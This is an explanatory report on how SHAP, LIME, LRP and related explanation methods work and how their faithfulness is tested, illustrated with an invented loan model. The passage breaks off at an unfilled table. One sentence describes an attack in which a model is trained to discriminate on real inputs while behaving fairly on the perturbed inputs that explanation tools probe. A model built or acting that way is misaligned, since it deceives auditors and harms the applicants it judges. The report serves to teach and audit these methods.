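# Explanation methods for deep learning in finance, medicine and psychology: what studies have used and what they show

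## What is an explanation of a deep learning model, and what would make it correct?

An explanation of a deep learning model describes, in terms a person can follow, why the model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans and patient records, and psychologists use them to look for signs of depression or to analyse recordings of brain activity. Nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from the model, so its builders and users add a separate method to supply them. The field that develops these methods is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). A recurring problem is that an explanation can satisfy the experts who read it and still misdescribe the model.

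### Why the weights of a network are not reasons

A deep network consists of many layers of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The first layer might receive income, debts and missed payments from a loan file, or the brightness values of the pixels in an X-ray. The last layer gives the output, such as a probability of default. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with known answers over a large set of examples and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

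Comparison with a linear model shows what is missing. A linear model computes

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where the x's are the inputs, the k's are the learned coefficients and a₀ is a constant. Each coefficient belongs to one named input. Its sign gives the direction of the influence and its size the strength, which is how Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the reading of such models. If x₁ is the number of missed payments and k₁ is 0.5, every missed payment adds 0.5 to the risk score, whoever the applicant is. Even here the reading has limits. When two inputs rise and fall together, as income and credit limit tend to, the coefficients no longer show reliably how much each one contributes.

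A weight in the fifth layer of a deep network multiplies the output of a unit that has already mixed many of the inputs several times over, so the weight does not correspond to any named quantity. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, concludes that no human can follow the whole path from input to output. Looking at single units is of limited help, because one unit often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. The network's outputs are not enough to show how it works either. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features of the data and the other on a brittle shortcut.

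Like deep networks, tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost are hard for people to interpret. They combine many decision trees, each a chain of if-then questions. One short tree is easy to read, but hundreds combined are very hard to follow. Tree ensembles are common on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as loan files or questionnaire answers. Many studies of explainable AI in finance, medicine and psychology explain tree ensembles, which are not deep learning. Researchers often apply the same explanation methods to both kinds of model, but a method that describes one well may not describe the other well.

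### Post hoc, local and global explanations

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after training and does not change the model. The most common methods in these sectors, SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), produce attributions, which are numbers for how much each input feature, pixel or word contributed to one output. The alternative is to train a model that people can understand directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with few inputs.

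Post hoc explanation carries a built-in risk of error. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the original model's behaviour. It cannot match the original everywhere, because people could then use the explanation instead. Even an accurate attribution leaves out a great deal. A heat map, for example, shows where in an image the network found its evidence, but not how it used that evidence. Rudin shows an image classifier whose heat map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its heat map for "transverse flute".

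The two approaches overlap. Molnar gives the example of a linear model, where multiplying each input by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the input's Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates for complicated models. People who read a linear model this way are already doing what a post hoc method does.

Explanations can be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of one application, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as which inputs matter most across all applicants. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while customers want local ones. In their example, a customer is told that the bank would have approved the mortgage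 if the average debt had been 15% lower. Neither kind can replace the other, because an input that hardly matters across a hundred thousand applicants can still decide one applicant's case.

### Faithful, plausible, or true of the world

Studies often merge three questions about an explanation: whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed; whether it is plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a person, usually an expert in the field; and whether it is true of the world, meaning that the feature it names is actually related to default, disease or depression. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language processing, popularized the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, though it credits earlier work for the two definitions. Medical studies still usually start from this distinction,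 as *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. The model would have accepted the same application from another postcode, and would still have rejected this one if the applicant had a clean payment record. The bank runs an explanation method, which gives missed payments as the reason. The loan officer finds this convincing because the applicant missed two payments last year and lenders have always treated missed payments as a warning. The explanation is plausible but wrong about why the model rejected the application. An applicant who acts on it will pay on time for a year, apply again and be rejected again, and a validator who relies on it will find nothing wrong with the model.

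Suppose that a better method names the postcode. This explanation is accurate, but it looks wrong to the officer because where people live is no reason to refuse those who can pay. She may well conclude that the method has failed, when the fault is in the model. An expert's objection alone does not show whether the explanation or the model is bad. A bank that chose its explanation method by asking loan officers which output they preferred would therefore tend to discard the methods that expose bad models.

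Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation, they write, may be the worst case here. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility only and has no place in a test of faithfulness: people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They object for a similar reason to scoring explanations against what an expert would have used. A model can be right for bad reasons or simply wrong, and a faithful explanation has to describe those cases too. (Their argument concerns ordinary models. When researchers build a model whose workings they know, they can compare an explanation with the right answer.)

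Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Similarly, according to *State over Tokens* (2025), a language model's written reasoning can set out a valid path to an answer and still omit factors that affected the answer.

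### How faithful is faithful enough?

"What the model computed" is still a loose phrase. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion, which is that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's output when the input changes slightly. This makes faithfulness measurable, but the result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen, as an example from Rudin shows. A model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that names race could match most of the model's predictions even though the model never receives race as an input. An observer using that explanation would predict the outputs for real case files fairly well, but would wrongly expect the output to change if only the race in a file were changed. Rudin suspects that journalists at ProPublica made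 this mistake when they fitted a model containing race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin does not claim to know whether COMPAS depends on race, only that the analysis could not show that it does.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and critics can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use, model and range of inputs. They want the same scrutiny applied to models described as interpretable by design. Many researchers regarded attention weights, the numbers in a language network that set how much each word draws on the others, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt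 on this. Researchers also have to measure faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### From the model to the world

The accurate explanation that names the postcode shows that the model relies on postcode, but not whether postcode is related to repayment. Residents of that district may default more often in the bank's records, in which case the model has learned a real pattern. Even then, the pattern would not show that living there makes anyone less able to pay.

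*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed that these questions can call for different calculations. It compared two versions of Shapley values. One credits only the inputs the model uses, and the other also spreads credit to correlated inputs. For a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, the second version credited body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

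Which version is better depends on who needs the explanation. On a model of loan default, the researchers set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that credits only the features the model uses, which is the version a rejected applicant needs. To test what would help a biologist, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that spreads credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40. All the models were linear or logistic regressions, not deep networks, but the same choice arises for any model. The researchers knew which genes were causal because they had simulated the response. In a real laboratory, the same method would also credit genes that merely vary along with the causal ones,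 so it would yield a list of candidates for further testing.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a model and its explanation can pass the usual checks even if the model does not reach its answers the way nature does. Scientists who explain a model to learn about nature usually compare its predictions with what happened and the explanation with the model. Neither comparison examines how the phenomenon itself works. The problem remains even with a perfect model and explanation, because a model can predict outcomes perfectly from correlations that play no part in producing them. Oh and Jin accept that accurate prediction is enough when prediction is the aim. When the aim is to learn about causes or mechanisms, they say, a faithful explanation supplies at most a hypothesis, which still needs support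 from theory, experiments or systems that scientists already understand.

### Who needs an explanation in finance, medicine and psychology

In finance, loan applicants want an explanation to tell them what to change. Validators, the bank staff who check a model independently of its developers, also need explanations, as do regulators. All three are asking about the bank's model, so faithfulness to that model matters most to them, and an explanation that merely sounds like good lending practice can do harm.

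*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how clinicians need to know whether a model relies on medically relevant factors and have to justify decisions to patients. Clinicians are also liable to mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the patient's body. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on software that supports clinical decisions, warns that they may take an explanation based on correlations for a statement of cause. Explanations are also not always in a form clinicians can use. Every study included in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, aimed its explanations at technical readers and did not account for how clinicians or patients would interpret them.

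In psychology, the person who wants the explanation is often the researcher, and the question is frequently more about the mind than about the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus in mental health research on what "explainability" means. Psychology also has its own difficulty, because its features are named after mental states. A system may score an advertisement on "attention" or "memory encoding", and a faithful explanation may show that a prediction depends on that score. Whether the score measures attention is a separate question, as *From metric to model*, a paper on consumer neuroscience, points out, and no explanation of the model can answer it.

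## How do SHAP, LIME and LRP arrive at an explanation?

SHAP, LIME and LRP each explain one output of a model by assigning a number to each input, but the numbers measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between the output and a reference output among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original model near the case being explained. LRP passes the output backwards through a network, dividing it among the units at each layer.

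An invented lender estimates the risk of default as

risk = 0.10 + 0.20m + 0.10d + 0.20md

where m is 1 if the applicant has missed payments and 0 if not, and d is 1 for high debt and 0 otherwise. The model has four possible outputs:

| | Low debt (d = 0) | High debt (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments (m = 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Missed payments (m = 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

We want to explain why an applicant with both problems has a risk of 0.60. Even with the whole formula, it is unclear how much of that risk comes from the missed payments, because 0.20 of it appears only when both problems are present. Any attribution has to assign that 0.20 somehow.

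### SHAP

SHAP takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among people who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP, with the inputs as the players and the model's output as the proceeds. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is then

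φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore an input's average effect over all possible orders of arrival.

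In the loan example, an absent input takes the value 0, so the baseline is an applicant with neither problem and a risk of 0.10. Adding missed payments first raises the risk by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. Adding them after high debt raises it by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60. Their attribution is the average, 0.30. High debt adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.20. The two attributions add up to 0.50, the difference between the applicant's risk and the baseline. Each includes half of the 0.20 increase that occurs only when both problems are present.

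Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that contribute equally to every set receive equal credit.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the value receives nothing.
- **Additivity:** the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from three conditions of their own. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness requires an absent input to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that an input's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

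These proofs take the value function as given, but the analyst has to construct one for the model. Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so the analyst must choose a baseline value to put in its place. If the baseline is changed to an applicant who has missed payments but has low debt (m = 1, d = 0, risk 0.30), missed payments receive 0, because the applicant and the baseline do not differ in them, and high debt receives the whole gap of 0.30. This reverses the ranking, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both attributions satisfy all the axioms, but the original compares the applicant with someone with a clean file, while the new one compares her with someone who has also missed payments.

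Neither set of numbers shows what would happen if the applicant changed something. Clearing her missed payments would lower the risk by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, but SHAP gave them 0.30 with one baseline and 0 with the other. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list treating attributions as the effects of such changes among the misreadings they found in published applied work.

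In practice, analysts usually compare the applicant with many baselines drawn from real data and average the results. The makeup of this background data matters as much as the choice of a single baseline. If the background contains only the two kinds of applicant just described, debt ranks above missed payments once more than a quarter of the background applicants have missed payments. How the data are coded can matter too. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that includes gender, explained using a baseline of all zeros. Being male receives an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0 and −10 when men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

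#### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, SHAP's result also depends on how it fills in absent inputs. If half the customers in the lender's records had both problems and half had neither, the marginal version of SHAP, also called interventional, would give 0.15 to missed payments and 0.10 to debt. It draws absent inputs from the background without regard to the known ones, so it runs the model on applicants with only one problem, who do not exist in the records. The conditional version fills in only values that fit the known inputs. An applicant with missed payments must then also have high debt, and vice versa, so the input added first accounts for the whole gap. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 0.125. Debt would receive half the credit even if the model ignored it, just as body mass index received credit in the mortality model that never used it.

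Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input the model does not use without violating the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, which in the conditional version depends on the data as well as the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten inputs received credit although the model did not use them. An auditor checking that a lender's model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from such a result that the model uses it. The same property may help an auditor who wants to know whether the model relies on that characteristic indirectly, through correlated inputs.

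Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management because the marginal one tests the model on implausible cases. Sarpong and Commey themselves recommend the marginal version as the default for tree ensembles. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Some of the confusion comes from the original paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional expectations but estimated it assuming independent inputs. Readers need to know which version a study used to interpret the "SHAP values" it reports.

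The conditional version is also much harder to compute. In an example from Chen and colleagues, conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet leaves few or no other people in the data to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of the applicant's inputs is unique in the data, any one of them identifies her, and all inputs receive equal credit regardless of what the model does. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to make the values unique. Analysts therefore average over similar people instead of identical ones or fit another model to estimate the missing values, but both methods introduce errors of their own.

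#### Getting the numbers in reasonable time

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires a value for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Software that works with any model therefore estimates SHAP values by sampling. One approach adds the inputs one at a time in many random orders and averages how much the value changes when each input is added. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

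Another, KernelSHAP, turns the task into a regression. It switches random sets of inputs on and off, records the outputs, and fits a linear model in which a set of size s has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match both exactly. In the loan model with the clean baseline, this forces the constant to be 0.10 and the two coefficients to add up to 0.50. On their own, missed payments add 0.20 and debt adds 0.10. The regression splits the remaining 0.20 equally because the two single-input sets have equal weight, and the result is again 0.30 and 0.20.

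Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling methods on three XGBoost tree ensembles for which they could compute exact SHAP values. On the models with 10 and 79 inputs, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled set with its complement converged fastest. On the model with 280 inputs, methods that allocate more samples to inputs with variable contributions did better. More sampling reduces only the sampling error, so a fully converged value still depends on the background data.

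For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every set of inputs. One variant computes marginal values exactly for the chosen background data. Another, path-dependent TreeSHAP, approximates conditional values. Where a tree splits on an absent input, this variant follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The two variants can give different results when inputs are correlated, and the name "TreeSHAP" covers both.

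SHAP values can be exact for tree ensembles, but no comparable exact shortcut exists for deep networks in general, so Deep SHAP approximates them. It treats each component of the network as if it were linear, calculates how strongly the component responds to a change from the baseline, and multiplies these responses backwards from the output to the inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) showed that, for marginal values, analysts should run such a calculation once per background case and average the results, instead of using the average case as a single baseline. If half the customers have both problems and half have neither, the average customer has m = d = 0.5, which matches no actual customer. Using that average as the baseline gives values of 0.175 and 0.125 instead of 0.15 and 0.10.

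### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs and so works with any kind of model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. The procedure has four steps:

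1. Describe the case by features a person can understand, such as words, patches of an image or columns of a loan file.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching some features off, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

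The fitted model, called a surrogate, minimizes

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, g the surrogate, z an altered copy, and Ω a penalty for complexity. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and so what counts as "near".

For the loan applicant, switching a feature off sets it to 0, which gives four combinations of the two features. A very narrow neighbourhood gives almost no weight to the clean file, because it differs from hers in both features. The fit then depends on comparing her with the two applicants who differ from her in one. Removing missed payments lowers the risk by 0.40 and removing debt lowers it by 0.30, and these are the coefficients. If all four combinations count equally, the coefficients become 0.30 and 0.20. Intermediate widths give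 values in between, such as about 0.33 and 0.23 when one change has a weight of one half and two changes have a weight of one quarter.

None of these settings is correct, and the loan model does not determine σ. The narrow fit shows the applicant the effect of changing one thing at a time, but it fails badly further away, predicting a risk of −0.10 for the clean file, whose actual risk is 0.10. The unweighted fit is off by 0.05 for every applicant, including the one it is supposed to explain, whose risk it puts at 0.55 instead of 0.60. SHAP's attributions add up to the gap between her risk and the baseline risk, here 0.50. LIME's coefficients need not add up to that gap, and in the narrow fit they total 0.70.

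The unweighted coefficients happen to equal the SHAP values for the clean baseline, but this agreement does not extend to larger models. If some risk arises only when three problems occur together, SHAP assigns a third of that risk to each problem, while an unweighted linear fit assigns a quarter to each. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression yields Shapley values if it uses the KernelSHAP weights and no complexity penalty. LIME's usual distance weights do not guarantee this result.

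#### Random samples and poor fits

Thirty on-off features have over a billion combinations, so LIME tests a random sample of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one timing example and considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant copies have little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of attempts to improve the method, list instability as one of LIME's five recurring problems. Explanations can change between repeated runs on the same case, as finance researchers have measured on credit data. Drawing more copies reduces the variation but takes longer, and the delay can be substantial when the model is a large network.

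A stable surrogate may still fit badly. If the model curves sharply or its inputs interact strongly even close to the case, no linear surrogate will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how closely the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies. In the unweighted loan example, the surrogate accounts for about 93% of the variation in the model's outputs (R²), but it misses that the two problems are worse together than apart, and this omission cannot be seen from its two coefficients. A good average fit should therefore be reported alongside the surrogate's error on the applicant herself.

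The choice of features can also make the true reason for a prediction impossible to express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model relies on the colour of the whole image, which no selection of patches can convey.

Within these limits, LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier was a support vector machine, not a deep network or a tree ensemble. The explanation of one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned to use words in the message headers as a shortcut.

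LIME and marginal SHAP share a weakness because both test the model on artificial cases, and a model can respond differently to those than to real ones. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones. LIME and KernelSHAP then produce explanations that hide the discrimination.

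### LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation works from inside the model. It needs the weights of the network and the activation of every unit, meaning the number the unit passed on for this particular input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it to show which pixels of an image counted for or against a classification. The output score becomes the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit k with weight wᵢₖ, the basic rule is

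relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ aₕwₕₖ

where Rₖ is the relevance of k and the sum covers all the units h that feed it. A unit's own relevance is the sum of what it receives. The process repeats layer by layer until it reaches the inputs.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

whose output is h₁ + h₂. ReLU, a common non-linear function in deep networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 both hidden units equal 3 and the output is 6, so each hidden unit receives a relevance of 3. In h₁ the inputs contributed 2 and 1, and they receive 2 and 1. In h₂ they contributed 4 and −1, which add up to 3, so they receive 4 and −1. In total x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets 0.

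The positive-contributions rule, also called the z⁺-rule, ignores negative contributions. Nothing changes in h₁, but in h₂ the whole relevance of 3 goes to x₁. The totals are now 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

Both results add up to 6. Only the first matches how the output responds to x₂. While both hidden units are active, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (2x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁, and x₂ cancels out. With x₁ held at 2, moving x₂ anywhere between −2 and 4 leaves the output at exactly 6. The credit of 1 under the positive rule records that x₂ helped to activate h₁ and leaves out that it held h₂ back by the same amount. An analyst who reads a heat map made with this rule as a map of what the output depends on will be misled. (Studies of brain signals face a different problem with cancellation, in suppressor variables, which help a model only by cancelling noise in another input.)

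LRP's main guarantee is conservation, meaning the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This is a weak condition. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output, so no input can count against the decision. They define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, so one network can have several legitimate LRP explanations.

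#### Choosing a rule

The basic rule fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the size of the denominator, but it loses some relevance. With ε = 1 at the two hidden units, the inputs of the small network receive 4.5 and 0, so a quarter of the relevance is lost. With ε = 0.001, they receive almost exactly 6 and 0.

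Published studies have used different values of ε in LRP. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* set ε to 1 in the final layer when explaining deep networks that classify images of tissue. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) set it to 0.001. These values alone are not enough to tell which study lost more relevance, because the loss also depends on the scale of the contributions in each network.

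Two further rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The γ-rule enlarges positive weights by a factor the analyst sets. With γ = 1, the small network gives about 5.43 and 0.57, and a larger γ moves the result towards the 5 and 1 of the positive rule. The αβ-rule splits relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, multiplies the two parts by α and β, and subtracts the second from the first. Conservation requires α − β = 1, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive rule. Some papers write the condition as α + β = 1 and make β negative, so anyone repeating a study has to check which convention it uses.

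Analysts often use different rules in different layers. The tissue study applied the αβ-rule in its convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) similarly combined the ε-rule and the αβ-rule for a deep network that detects emotions from brain recordings, using a software package's preset values of α = 2 and β = 1. Analysts do not always choose rules for faithfulness. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that these same values had been shown to produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies the need to adjust or mix rules for each dataset as the main drawback of these variants. Adjusting the rules until the heat map looks right to an expert selects for plausibility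 rather than faithfulness.

LRP also has an implicit baseline. Lundberg and Lee point out that it is equivalent to DeepLIFT, the method on which Deep SHAP builds, with every unit's reference activation fixed at zero. For a network with ReLU units and no added constants, such as the small example above, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by the slope of the output at that point. The slopes are 3 and 0 and the inputs are 2 and 1, so the results are again 6 and 0.

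### Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations

**Grad-CAM** makes heat maps for convolutional networks, the usual deep networks for images. The last convolutional layer contains a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase at each grid position would change the score of a class, such as "pneumonia", and averages these slopes over each map to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. The heat map can be no finer than the grid, and its values do not add up to the score. The averaging can also hide evidence, because a pattern that raises the score on the left of an image and lowers it equally on the right has an average slope of zero and drops out. Sarpong and Commey describe a later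 variant, HiResCAM, which skips the averaging for this reason.

**Integrated gradients** also starts from slopes but takes them along a path, because the slope at the input can mislead. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so x would seem hardly to matter. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline to the input, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The attributions add up to the change in output, here 0.993. If the loan model accepts fractional values of m and d, the method gives 0.30 and 0.20 from the clean baseline, and 0 and 0.30 from the baseline with missed payments. These match the SHAP values, though the two methods do not agree for every model. Integrated gradients needs a model with usable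 slopes, which rules out tree ensembles, whose outputs move in steps. The baseline matters as much as it does for SHAP. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on a dark region.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe an altered case for which the model's output would be different, instead of giving attributions. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes them for patients as alternative scenarios with proposed changes to improve an outcome. If the invented lender approves anyone with a risk below 0.40, the applicant has two counterfactuals. Without the missed payments her risk would be 0.20, and without the high debt it would be 0.30. Either change is enough, so which one she is told depends on how the search measures the size of a change and which inputs it may alter. If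 the lender lowers the limit to 0.25, only clearing the missed payments works. Running the altered case through the model immediately confirms that its output changes, which is an advantage over attributions. The applicant may still be unable to make the change, and making it may not affect her actual chance of repaying.

All six methods explain single outputs, but analysts often average attributions over many cases to see how a model behaves overall. Basic SHAP, LIME and many counterfactual searches are model-agnostic, meaning they can be used with any type of model. LRP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients work only with certain types, so Mumuni and Mumuni call them model-specific.

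| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Model outputs for altered inputs, and a baseline or background data; the tree and deep versions also need the model's internals | One number per input, adding up to the output minus the baseline output (approximately in some versions) | Baseline or background; marginal or conditional version; number of samples |
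| LIME | Model outputs for altered inputs | Coefficients of a simple surrogate fitted near the case | Features; how to switch them off; distance measure and width; number of samples; length of the explanation |
| LRP | Weights and activations of a layered network | One relevance score per input or pixel, adding up to the output if the rule conserves relevance | Rule for each layer; values of ε, γ, α and β |
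| Grad-CAM | A convolutional network with its feature maps and slopes | A coarse heat map for one class | Layer; class; how to display the map |
| Integrated gradients | A model with usable slopes, and a baseline | One number per input, adding up to the output minus the baseline output | Baseline; path; number of steps |
| Counterfactual explanation | Model outputs for altered inputs, and a target outcome | One or more altered cases that reach the target | Target; which inputs may change; how to measure the size of a change |

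## How can an explanation be checked for accuracy?

SHAP and LIME can give different numbers for the same loan applicant even when both are calculated correctly. To judge which explanation is more accurate, researchers cannot compare them with how the model actually produced its output, so they test what should happen if an explanation is accurate. For example, removing the inputs it lists as important should change the output, and scrambling the model should change the explanation. Each test checks only one of these expected results, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

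### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. Suppose a model gives a case a score of 0.90. Removing the three top-ranked inputs lowers the score to 0.35, a fall of 0.55, while removing three random inputs lowers it to 0.80, a fall of 0.10. The random removal is the control, because removing almost anything can disturb a model, and a fall of 0.55 would mean little if random inputs produced one of 0.50. The tester should average over many random draws, since a single draw can include an important input by luck. The result shows that the output depends much more on the three top-ranked inputs than on a typical three, but not that they are in the right order or that their attributions are the right size.

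In an insertion test, the tester starts from an empty input, restores the top-ranked features first and measures how quickly the score recovers.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these ideas into two widely used scores for models that classify text:

comprehensiveness = score for the whole text − score without the selected words

sufficiency = score for the whole text − score for the selected words alone

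A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the invented case, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the three inputs alone gave a score of 0.85, sufficiency would be 0.05. For explanations that rank every word, the benchmark averages both measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

The benchmark also contains passages that people marked as evidence, so it can measure plausibility separately from faithfulness. On a deep network that classified film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings, and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.330. The network's attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME did, so a developer choosing by agreement with people would have picked attention, even though its comprehensiveness was only 0.129. The tests are less informative when the model performs poorly. On reports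 of medical trials, which the network classified badly, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006 and the random ranking's was −0.001.

The two scores can also prefer different explanations of the same output. Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's risk at 0.90, and two rival explanations each name one reason:

| Reason named | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with it alone | Sufficiency |
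|---|---|---|---|---|
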